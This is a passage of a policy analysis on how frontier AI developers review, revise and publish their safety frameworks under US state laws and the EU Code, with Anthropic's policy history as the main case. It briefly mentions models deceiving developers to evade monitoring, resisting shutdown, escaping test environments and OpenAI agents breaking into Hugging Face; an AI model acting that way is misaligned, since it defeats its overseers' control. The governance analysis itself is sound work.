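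A random sample of 40 commitments from 160 will miss any particular one three times out of four. Commitments on thresholds, release decisions and the security of weights are too important to miss, so a better design would test all of them and sample only the rest.

The two commitments without a verdict were to consult experts "where appropriate" and to update threat models "regularly". No evidence could show that the company had broken either, so recording them as compliant would be misleading. The reviewer should treat them as defects in the framework and cover them in the adequacy part of the assessment. Stelling and colleagues found similar wording in most of the frameworks they read, even for decisions as important as pausing development. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such wording with conditions. The company would then state which events oblige it to consult an expert.

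Companies have a legal reason to check adherence even if they haven't signed the Code. Besides requiring compliance, California forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that has checked is in a better position to use that exception. But a written list of departures could help a prosecutor. Employees know this, and Homewood and colleagues warn that they may hold back for fear of retaliation or legal trouble, and suggest private interviews and anonymous reporting. A company that finds no departures in a busy year should consider whether its staff felt able to report them.

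### Who reviews and who approves

None of the state laws names a reviewer or an approver. The Code doesn't assign the framework assessment to a particular person either, but its description of how a company should divide responsibility for risk suggests a workable arrangement.

In the Code's model arrangement, executives such as the head of research are responsible for the risks from the models they build. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not run the business activities that create them. An internal auditor, or someone in a similar position, assures the board that the system works. A board committee oversees all of this.

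The risk officer is best placed to lead the adequacy assessment, with researchers supplying test results and launch plans. Internal auditors should lead the adherence assessment, because the people who carried out the commitments shouldn't assess their own work. The board committee should then approve both. For small and medium-sized companies, the Code gives board approval of the framework assessment as an example of adequate oversight.

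The review needs both people who know compliance and people who know frontier AI. When Homewood and colleagues rated possible outside reviewers, they found that the big accounting firms had extensive experience of compliance reviews but little knowledge of frontier AI, while firms that test AI models knew the technology but had little experience of compliance reviews. The same division probably exists inside a company. An auditor can confirm that a test took place on the promised date, but may not notice that the test has become too easy.

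Many companies may not have these people. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework described a role like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. Some companies may have such staff without mentioning them. Companies without such staff could appoint a senior person from outside the research and product teams, or hire outsiders to review adherence. Independent audits remain uncommon, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standardised audits exist.

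Under the Code, a framework is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. A company could therefore name its head of product as the only approver, although that person has the most to gain from a loose threshold. The board committee should insist that its own approval be required. It should see the forecasts, the full list of departures and any objections from staff, because a one-page summary from the executives responsible for the risks would give it little to question.

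## Deciding on changes and publishing them

At the end of a review, the company can leave its framework unchanged, make a minor edit or make a material modification. State law imposes duties only for a material modification, and the company decides whether it has made one.

### What the company must publish

In California, New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days. A minor edit needs no justification and has no specific deadline, but it must eventually appear on the website because the published framework must be the one the company follows. A review that changes nothing leaves no public record unless the company chooses to post a dated note about it.

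It isn't clear when the 30 days start. Suppose a board approves a looser threshold on 1 March and the change takes effect on 1 April. The deadline is 31 March if a company "makes" a modification by approving it, or 1 May if it does so by putting it into effect. On either reading, a change that takes effect on approval can guide the company's decisions for up to 30 days before the public sees it, and the company could release a model in that time.

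The EU Code divides things differently. A signatory must include a changelog with every update, however small.

| | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Material modifications | Every update |
| Explanation | A justification | A changelog describing how and why the framework changed |
| Version number and date | Not required | Required |
| Who must receive the text | The public, with redactions allowed | The AI Office, without redactions |
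| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
| Review with no change | Nothing to publish | No update to send |

If a company confirms a material change on Thursday 10 December 2026 and it takes effect that day, the AI Office must have access by 17 December, while Californians may have to wait until 9 January. The AI Office's copy isn't public, though, and the Code requires signatories to publish a summary of their framework only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

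The state laws don't require companies to keep earlier editions online, so anyone who wants to compare a new framework with the old one may need to have saved a copy.

### What counts as material

None of the three laws appears to define a material modification, and the states don't seem to have published guidance on what counts as one. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text uses the words "material modifications" in its definition of a frontier model, but there the phrase means further training of a model. New York may settle the question first, because the office that will oversee its law has broad power to make rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

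Until then, companies have to rely on the ordinary legal meaning of "material". In American securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For a safety framework, the nearest equivalent is a reasonable reader who wants to know how the company limits catastrophic risk. That reader would care about any change that could alter a decision to train, release or use a model, that strengthens or weakens a safeguard, or that removes a promise outsiders could check. Tightening a rule can therefore be as material as loosening it.

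Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offers several real borderline cases. They are useful examples even though some came before the state laws and, as explained below, Anthropic doesn't treat the policy as its California framework.

In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote on its ASL-3 security standard, the protection it requires for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" on the web page that lists its updates. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing the model, not from an employee stealing it. That may be right, but the edit would probably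 be material because it changed which thieves the company had to stop.

In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for models that automate AI research. Anthropic said on its web page that the update didn't significantly change the policy's substance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says much the same in the changelog but adds that the rewording involved "some substantive changes". The threshold helps determine when Anthropic must have outsiders review its published risk assessments, so the new wording probably passes the test too.

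In 2024, Anthropic replaced the tests it used to measure how well its models could work on their own. It later acknowledged that one could read its policy as also requiring an update to the policy document. A company that keeps its tests in an internal manual could make them much easier without changing its framework. It is uncertain whether a court would treat the manual as part of the framework.

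Anthropic's safety goals raise a similar question, because they are in a separate roadmap and the company could weaken one without issuing a new version of the policy. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the goals that Anthropic has completed or meaningfully changed. In October, for example, the company removed a goal on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards because it had met the goal early.

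Suppose a company's framework allows up to 1% of jailbreaks to succeed, and three separate updates raise that limit to 1.5%, 2% and 3%. Each update might look minor, but together they triple the limit. The reviewer should compare each proposed version with the one approved at the last full review, as well as with the current one.

A company that is unsure whether a change is material should treat it as material. Writing a justification takes little work, while a violation in California can cost up to $1 million. Lawyers may still prefer to say little, because the ban on materially misleading statements also applies to the justification.

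The state laws don't set a standard for the justification. In its changelog for May 2026, Anthropic says it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader learns the purpose of the change but not whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross. A useful justification would give the old and new wording, the evidence for the change, and its likely effect on the company's current models.

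### Redactions

State law lets companies redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A redaction can hide a material change. If a company redacts its limit on successful jailbreaks and later raises it from 1% to 5%, it must publish the new edition, but readers will see the same black line as before. The company could also redact part of its justification. Agarwal, a practitioner quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, expects companies to redact their frameworks more heavily than their transparency reports, because the frameworks deal more with risk assessments and cybersecurity.

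The five-year rule gives investigators a way to recover redacted text, but it doesn't cover anything else, including the notes from the review. A company that published its framework in full could therefore delete the old edition from its website without breaching the rule. The statutes don't specify when the five years start, though the publication date is the natural choice.

### Anthropic's nine versions

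Anthropic has kept the most detailed public record of changes. By July 2026, it had issued nine versions of its policy. The dates and stated reasons below come from its changelog and web page, and the last column is an assessment of whether each version requires more or less of the company.

| Version | Effective date | Days since previous | What prompted it | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
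| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First edition | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Lessons from the first year | Mixed: a new threshold for AI research, but less frequent testing |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Not stated | Mixed: a new weapons threshold, but no more promise to design the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Not stated, but ASL-3 took effect eight days later | Looser: security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
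| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Experience and competition | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Readers' comments | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Not stated | Tighter: more power for an oversight body |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | A better account of the threat | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Further discussion of a threshold | Mixed |

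Version 2.0 came closest to a yearly review. Anthropic checked its compliance with its own policy and found four shortfalls, including a round of tests that it had finished three days late. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed work. The longer interval could well have produced better tests, but it also meant that Anthropic relaxed a rule after finding that it had missed it.

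The timing of version 2.2 is more awkward, because Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 and activated it for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. The company may have had good reasons, but a change that makes a rule easier to meet a week before it first applies needs a fuller explanation than most.

Under version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic considers its AI research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and efficiency together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, the pace has doubled when the yearly gain reaches 81-fold.

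The July update dealt with a harder case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. Progress would then be twice as fast as without them, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because there would be no sign of runaway acceleration. The reasoning is sensible, but the decision makes the threshold harder to reach than if progress were simply compared with what it would have been without AI tools.

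Four months after the stricter wording of July, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it said in a 10 November filing for its planned share sale that it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably hadn't met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true.

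### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying models if its safeguards fell behind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy's first edition set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. If Anthropic couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

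Version 3.0 replaced that promise with separate lists of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ greatly for models that automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that even top-tier states couldn't steal or misuse such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results.

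Anthropic still promises to delay its models, but only in certain circumstances, which the July text sets out as follows:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
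- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

In return, Anthropic agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its models together and explaining whether their benefits justify the risks. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

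Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses and the others don't, it says, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had also found it too rigid to list exact safeguards for future models in advance, and preferred to require a convincing argument that a model is safe. It acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

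Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the dispute in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

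The remaining commitments to delay will also rarely apply. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are often a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Strong evidence about every competitor's safety measures is even harder to get, and the policy says that Anthropic will often lack the information to decide.

Supporters of the change answer that the old pledge was never as firm as it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar promises. On that view, version 3.0 only makes this flexibility explicit. But the old pledge had some force because breaking it would have been embarrassing. Anthropic now has more discretion, which leaves critics with less to hold it to.

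Later events give some support to both sides. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted this, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company delayed a model without a rule forcing it to, but it also chose the length of the delay and the standard it had to meet, and no outsider could have insisted on either.

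The February change also exposes a gap in California's law. SB 53 was already in force, and Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect, well within 30 days. But Anthropic says in a footnote to the policy that it meets SB 53's requirements through separate compliance documents. If so, the 30-day rule didn't cover that year's best-known change to a safety framework.

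Calvin argues that Anthropic's separate compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a company could drop its most important promises without materially modifying the document the state enforces. A court might not accept splitting commitments between documents this way, because California requires a framework to describe how the company manages risks from internal use. The ban on materially misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, whichever document it appears in.

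### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the others

The other companies' histories are shorter, and the dates below run only to the end of 2025.

| Company | Document | Editions | Time between editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023, April 2025 | 16 months |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 | 9 months, then 7 months |
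| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft in February 2025, full edition in August 2025 | 6 months |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | – |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | – |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | – |

The dates fall in February 2025 because the Seoul commitments were due at the Paris summit that month. A fixed date can therefore make companies produce a document, though it doesn't always work. In its draft, xAI promised a revised version within three months but took six.

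OpenAI's second edition set clearer criteria for deciding which risks to track and added reports on how well safeguards work. It also stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk and added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's updates mostly widened its framework. The second version added recommended security levels, and the third added a threshold for harmful manipulation and covered models that might resist being shut down.

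In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Two weeks later, OpenAI placed its GPT-6 Astra model at the Critical level for cyberattacks under the Preparedness Framework, so the old system of levels was still in use. It is unclear whether OpenAI had published a finished rewrite by early December.

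The 30-day rule wouldn't necessarily require OpenAI to publish the new text. The deadline would start only when OpenAI made the change, not when it announced a rewrite. And if OpenAI rewrote only the Preparedness Framework, not the Frontier Governance Framework it uses for state law, it could argue that it didn't have to publish the new text or a reason for the change.

### More revisions, not always more safety

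Some leading developers already revise their frameworks more than once a year. Anthropic made eight updates, 128 days apart on average, including four in the 134 days after version 3.0. Google DeepMind's updates came seven to nine months apart. OpenAI took 16 months to update its Preparedness Framework. The other companies each have a single 2025 edition, so there is little evidence of how often they revise.

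Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework drew on lessons from the first year, and the later updates came from new arguments, readers' comments and changing views of the threats. Anthropic did not cite the passing of a year as a reason for any of these changes.

Frequent revision shows that people at the company are paying attention to the document, but their revisions can also loosen it. Of Anthropic's eight updates, only version 3.2 clearly tightened the policy without loosening anything. It gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, more power, including the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a risk report, but also let it share the unredacted reports with as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

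Loosening a rule doesn't always reduce safety. A company that drops a useless test has more time for a good one, and a rule that nobody can follow provides no protection. To judge a revision, readers need to know what the company did differently afterwards, which changelogs rarely cover.

Frequent edits can also leave much of a framework unexamined. Most of Anthropic's updates changed only a few provisions. It revised the whole policy in October 2024 and again 16 months later, in February 2026. A yearly review of the whole document would have been due in October 2025. Anthropic may have done one and found nothing to change, in which case the review wouldn't appear in its changelog.

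## What must happen between yearly reviews

Even if a company leaves its framework alone for a year, it must report serious incidents within hours or days, publish a report with each new model, and send the states regular summaries of the risks from its own use of its models. Signatories to the EU Code must also keep their reports on individual models up to date. Most of these reports cover one event or one model and leave the framework as it was. But the Code requires a company to reopen its framework early if something undermines it. Under state law, whether a company must do so depends on what it has promised.

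### Incident reports

The shortest deadline is 24 hours. In all three states, a developer has that long to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, after finding that a critical safety incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or badly hurt. National Law Review describes this duty as separate from the ordinary incident report, so a company in New York should expect to make both reports.

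The ordinary incident report is due within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. California's period starts the day the developer discovers the incident, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

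Suppose engineers find strong evidence of an incident at 9 a.m. on Friday 5 March 2027, and the company confirms it a week later. The company must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March, before it has confirmed the incident. California's deadline is 20 March if the company "discovered" the incident on 5 March, or 27 March if discovery requires confirmation.

Many serious events fall outside these rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law give the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

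- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

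If a thief copied the weights of a company's most capable model, the company would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. A model breaking into another firm's servers might not be a reportable incident either, which matters for the incidents of 2026.

The EU Code covers more and sets its deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights (Samwald et al.). The five-day category includes the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, and they also apply if it has good reason to suspect this.

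The EU also requires more information afterwards. A state report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and later amendments are optional. A signatory must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. State laws don't require this analysis, which anyone deciding whether a framework needs to change would want.

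### Reports at each launch

The state laws require a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. For companies that launch something almost every month, this is the most frequent deadline.

"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party. It doesn't cover use by the company's own staff, or giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. A company must therefore publish a report when it releases a model to even a few paying customers, but it could run an unreleased model inside its own systems for months without publishing anything about it.

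Developers have more discretion over when to report on modified models. California law requires each framework to describe how the company decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company that sets a high threshold could add tools, extend the time its model spends reasoning and train it further without reporting again.

The risk assessments behind a large developer's report cover only the model in question, not the framework. A company could measure a whole year's models against the same outdated threshold, and the launch duty wouldn't require it to fix the threshold, even if its own reports showed the problem.

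### Quarterly summaries of internal use

The internal-use summaries partly fill the gap left by the definition of "deploy". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

The states give companies different amounts of control over that schedule. In California, a company can set its own reasonable schedule if it informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York's office must agree to any alternative. Illinois law also refers to its agency's agreement, but it is unclear whether the agency must approve the schedule or only later updates to it.

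New York's guidance makes filings due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review. A summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due on 30 April, so if a company finished an assessment on 2 January, the state might not hear of it for 118 days. The company could release the model to the public in that time, and the state would then receive the transparency report before the summary.

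The words "any assessment" create a larger weakness. The company must summarise the assessments it has made, but the duty doesn't fix how often it must make them. A framework must describe how the company assesses risk from internal use, so the company can't ignore the subject, but it could commit itself to very few assessments. The summaries are also confidential, so outside researchers can't use them to judge whether the framework still fits.

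### Reports on individual models in Europe

Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report for each model they place on the market. It explains why the company considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 of the Code requires the company to update that report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples are:

- One of the conditions the company listed in advance as invalidating its case has come about.
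- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed or will change materially.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New evidence, such as a much better testing method, suggests that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

A company must finish the update within a reasonable time. If it deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update before the changed version reaches the market. It must then give the AI Office the new report within five business days of confirming it. A company acting in good faith can delay a report or update by up to 15 business days to avoid holding up a launch, but it must send an interim version straight away.

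The Code also requires a company to update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The company can skip an update only if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if the company will launch a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk under a test in the Code's appendix.

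Suppose a company reports on its best model on 1 March 2027 and then gives it new tools. An updated report is due by 1 September. If the company plans to launch a stronger model on 20 September, it can skip the update, because the new model will need a full report anyway. The Code doesn't specify what happens if that launch slips to November. The sensible reading is that the exception lapses and the company owes the update at once, since otherwise a company could avoid updates by repeatedly announcing a launch.

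The six-month rule therefore has little effect on companies that replace their best model every few weeks. It matters more when a company's best model stays the same for a long time, while customers find new uses for it and attackers find new ways around its safeguards.

For an update, Measure 1.2 requires the company to identify and analyse the model's risks again, decide whether they are acceptable and strengthen the safeguards if they aren't, although it needn't repeat parts of the earlier assessment that still hold. A company could do all this without changing its framework. But if what it learns gives it reasonable grounds to think the framework is inadequate, the Code also requires a framework assessment.

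### Does an incident force a change?

| Duty | Deadline | Does it reopen the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of imminent danger (states) | 24 hours | No |
| Incident report (states) | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California | No |
| Incident report (EU) | 2 to 15 days | Not by itself, but the incident may be grounds for a framework assessment |
| Transparency report (states) | At or before launch | No |
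| Internal-use summary (states) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | No |
| Model Report update (EU) | Reasonable time, and every six months for the most capable models | Not by itself |
| Early framework assessment (EU) | No number of days | Yes |
| Company's own triggers (states) | Whatever the framework promises | Yes, if the company has listed any |
| Yearly review (states and EU) | One year | Yes |

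None of the three state laws directly requires a company to change or even reread its framework after a critical safety incident. If a loss of control killed someone in March, a company could report it, leave its framework alone until December and still meet the yearly minimum.

A prosecutor could argue indirectly that a company had to review its framework after an incident. The framework must describe how the company responds to incidents, and the company must do what it describes. If that response includes a review of the framework, the company must do one. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to follow the framework and up to $3 million for each later one.

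The ban on misleading statements could also require a company to correct its framework between reviews. Suppose the framework says staff can shut down any of the company's models within minutes, and an incident proves that they can't. The company could then hardly claim to believe the statement in good faith. But the law prohibits "making" a false statement, and a court might not treat leaving an old document online as making one. The company could also improve its shutdown procedure, which might make the framework's text accurate again.

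New York could go further through regulation. The office that administers its law can consider extra reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident. A rule requiring companies to explain what they learned from each incident would fit easily within that power, but a rule requiring them to review the framework would be easier to challenge. The legislature set a yearly minimum and left any earlier review to the companies' own criteria.

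Requiring a change after every incident would also be a mistake. If an employee ignored a sound rule, the company needs to enforce it, and rewriting it could make matters worse. It would be better to require a prompt review and leave the company free to conclude that the framework is adequate.

### Event triggers

The EU Code comes close to that requirement. Under Measure 1.3, signatories must assess their framework before the twelve months are up if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy, or their adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined".

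A company must assess its framework between yearly reviews if it can foresee that a material change in how it develops models will make the risks from at least one model unacceptable. This might apply to a company that planned to let its models run most of their successors' training with little human checking. That company would have to assess the framework before making the change.

**Serious incidents and near misses** count if they are likely to indicate that the risks from at least one of the company's models are unacceptable. They can involve the company's own models "or similar models", so an accident at one laboratory can oblige its competitors to look at their frameworks too. For instance, if one company's agent escaped from a type of isolated test environment that several others used, those companies would have reason to check whether their frameworks relied on it.

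The risks may change between yearly reviews. A safeguard may have become less effective, perhaps because someone has published a reliable way around it, or a model may have developed new capabilities or tendencies. Likely future changes count as well as past ones.

Companies may find it difficult to learn about each other's incidents. The Code directs signatories to look for serious incidents in media reports, research papers, social media and incident databases. The reports that companies send to American states are exempt from public-records laws, so a competitor will usually learn of an incident only if the company involved or a journalist discloses it.

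The Code also sets no fixed deadline for starting or finishing an early assessment. After completing one, a company must make any appropriate update "without undue delay". A company that took three months over the assessment could argue that the work was complicated, and the AI Office would have to judge whether it was.

The state laws let the developer choose what triggers an update. Its framework must describe how it revisits and updates the document, including "any criteria that trigger updates". The word "any" suggests that a developer may have no such criteria. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while in California it must describe how the developer "approaches" it. A New York official could more easily object to a framework that only promised updates from time to time.

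A company that chooses its own review triggers can fit them to the safeguards it knows are fragile, even if those triggers would make no sense for a competitor. But the penalties discourage precision, because a company that sets a better, more specific trigger takes on more legal risk. A prosecutor can check the dates if a company promises a review within 30 days whenever one of its agents enters a computer system without permission, but it will seldom be clear that a company broke a promise to review its framework after "significant developments".

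### What companies have promised

The leading developers had review clauses before the states required them. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Amazon's framework committed each company to a review at least once a year. Google DeepMind's September 2025 edition used almost the same test as the EU Code, requiring a review at least once a year, and sooner if the company had reasonable grounds to think that the framework or the company's adherence to it had been undermined. Microsoft's framework called for a discussion every six months of how to improve the document. Companies may have reworded these clauses since.

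Anthropic's current policy relies mainly on its regular risk reports and the roughly yearly outside check. A risk report might well expose a weakness in the policy, but its purpose is to assess the models.

Most of the events these frameworks describe in detail concern models too. When a model crosses a capability threshold, for example, the company must add safeguards or get an outside review of its risk assessment. Such a rule is different from one that requires the company to reconsider whether the threshold was in the right place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does let an outside event change the company's requirements, but that event is a competitor's risky release, which could lead OpenAI to loosen them.

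Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework for state law that is separate from their better-known safety policy, so a state might be unable to enforce a review clause that appears only in the better-known policy.

### Who decides that a trigger has been met

The weakness of every event trigger is that the developer judges whether it has occurred. The people who decide whether a near miss has undermined the framework may also have to repeat months of work or postpone a launch if it has. That could lead them to decide that an incident was a one-off, even if they are acting in good faith.

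The Code limits this discretion with an objective test. A company that has reasonable grounds for an assessment must do one, whatever its managers believe, and the AI Office can later disagree with their judgment. Under state law, a prosecutor must start from the company's own wording. Neither approach helps much if the company never notices the event, and most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored did poorly on tracking outside changes.

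The usual reply is that a fixed date acts as a backstop. Nobody has to decide whether 31 December has arrived, and a company can't avoid the review by arguing that the year was uneventful. A simple calculation shows how the two work together. Suppose that events that undermine a framework are spread evenly through the year, that the company recognises a share *p* of them and assesses the framework within *d* months, and that the yearly review catches the rest. An event that the company misses waits six months on average, so:

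average wait in months = p × d + (1 − p) × 6

With no triggers, the average wait between an event and its review is six months. If the company recognises half the events and takes a month to assess each one, the average wait falls to three and a half months. If it recognises 80% of them, the wait falls to two months. The fixed date limits the damage when a trigger fails, but most of the improvement comes from recognising events early.

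The calculation probably overstates the value of the yearly review, because it assumes the review catches everything the triggers missed. A company that explained away a near miss in March could easily do the same in December, particularly if the same people are in charge. The EU Code reduces this danger by requiring each assessment to list any departures from the framework since the previous assessment. If the framework included the Code's triggers, failing to act on one would belong on that list. The state laws don't require the yearly review to look back at all.

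## Checking that a review took place and had substance

A company that skips the yearly review California requires breaks the law but may not face a fine. It also does not have to tell anyone when it has done a review. A regulator, auditor or journalist who wants to know whether a review took place therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, and on penalties that legislators wrote for other failures.

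### Whether a missed review carries a penalty

California's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), lists four violations by large frontier developers:

- failing to publish a required document, or send it to the state, in compliant form
- making a false or misleading statement of the kind the law bans
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with the company's own framework

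Each violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) has the same list, but sets maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois Senate Republicans (2026) give the same maximums for Illinois as for New York. Only the state's attorney general can bring these cases.

A missed review isn't on either list. The law firm Steptoe gives failing to "publish or update" the framework as an example of a punishable violation, but the California section mentions only publishing. An attorney general would have to pursue a missed review indirectly.

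The easiest way to penalize a missed review is through the company's own promises about updating its framework, which it must keep. If a framework promises a full review every December and nobody does one, the company has failed to comply with its framework, which is one of the violations that can be fined. If the framework promises only to revisit the document "regularly", the attorney general has a much weaker case. The company's wording therefore helps determine whether it can be fined for missing the state's deadline.

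A company that announces a review it never did has made a false statement, which is also on the list. An attorney general could try to argue that a framework nobody has reviewed for a year is no longer a "compliant document", but that argument is weaker because an old framework can still cover all ten required topics.

California also has its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. LawAI expects the state to use it to enforce AB 2013, a law on disclosing training data that has no penalty of its own. Missing a review is unlawful, so the state might be able to use the Unfair Competition Law here too, although a company would reply that SB 53 has a penalty section and that legislators left the review out of it. The penalty would be only $2,500 per violation, but a court could also order the company to carry out the review.

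New York fines a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement, the form that lists its owners, offices and contacts. The fine for filing a year late could reach $365,000, while there is no stated fine for a review that is a year late. New York's office could fix this without new legislation, because it can add reporting requirements (New York State Senate). If it required a short yearly statement giving the date and scope of the review, a company that sent nothing would arguably have failed to transmit a required document, and one that made up a review would have made a false statement.

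Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

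Those fines are for breaches of the Act, and the Code is voluntary. If a signatory skipped its framework assessment, the AI Office would have to show that the company had breached a duty under the Act, such as assessing and mitigating systemic risk. It would be simpler for the Office to ask for the written assessment, because the Commission can fine a company that refuses to answer or supplies false information.

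### Evidence open to an outsider

No regime requires a company to publish the review itself, so an outsider has to combine several partial sources.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Version dates and archived copies | How long each part of the framework has gone unchanged | A review that changes nothing leaves no new version |
| Changelogs and justifications | Which parts the company reconsidered, and its reasons | The company chooses what to mention |
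| System cards and transparency reports | Whether the company applied its thresholds and safeguards as written | Each covers one model, mostly in summary |
| Investor filings and court papers | Statements the company made under other legal duties | They rarely discuss the framework |
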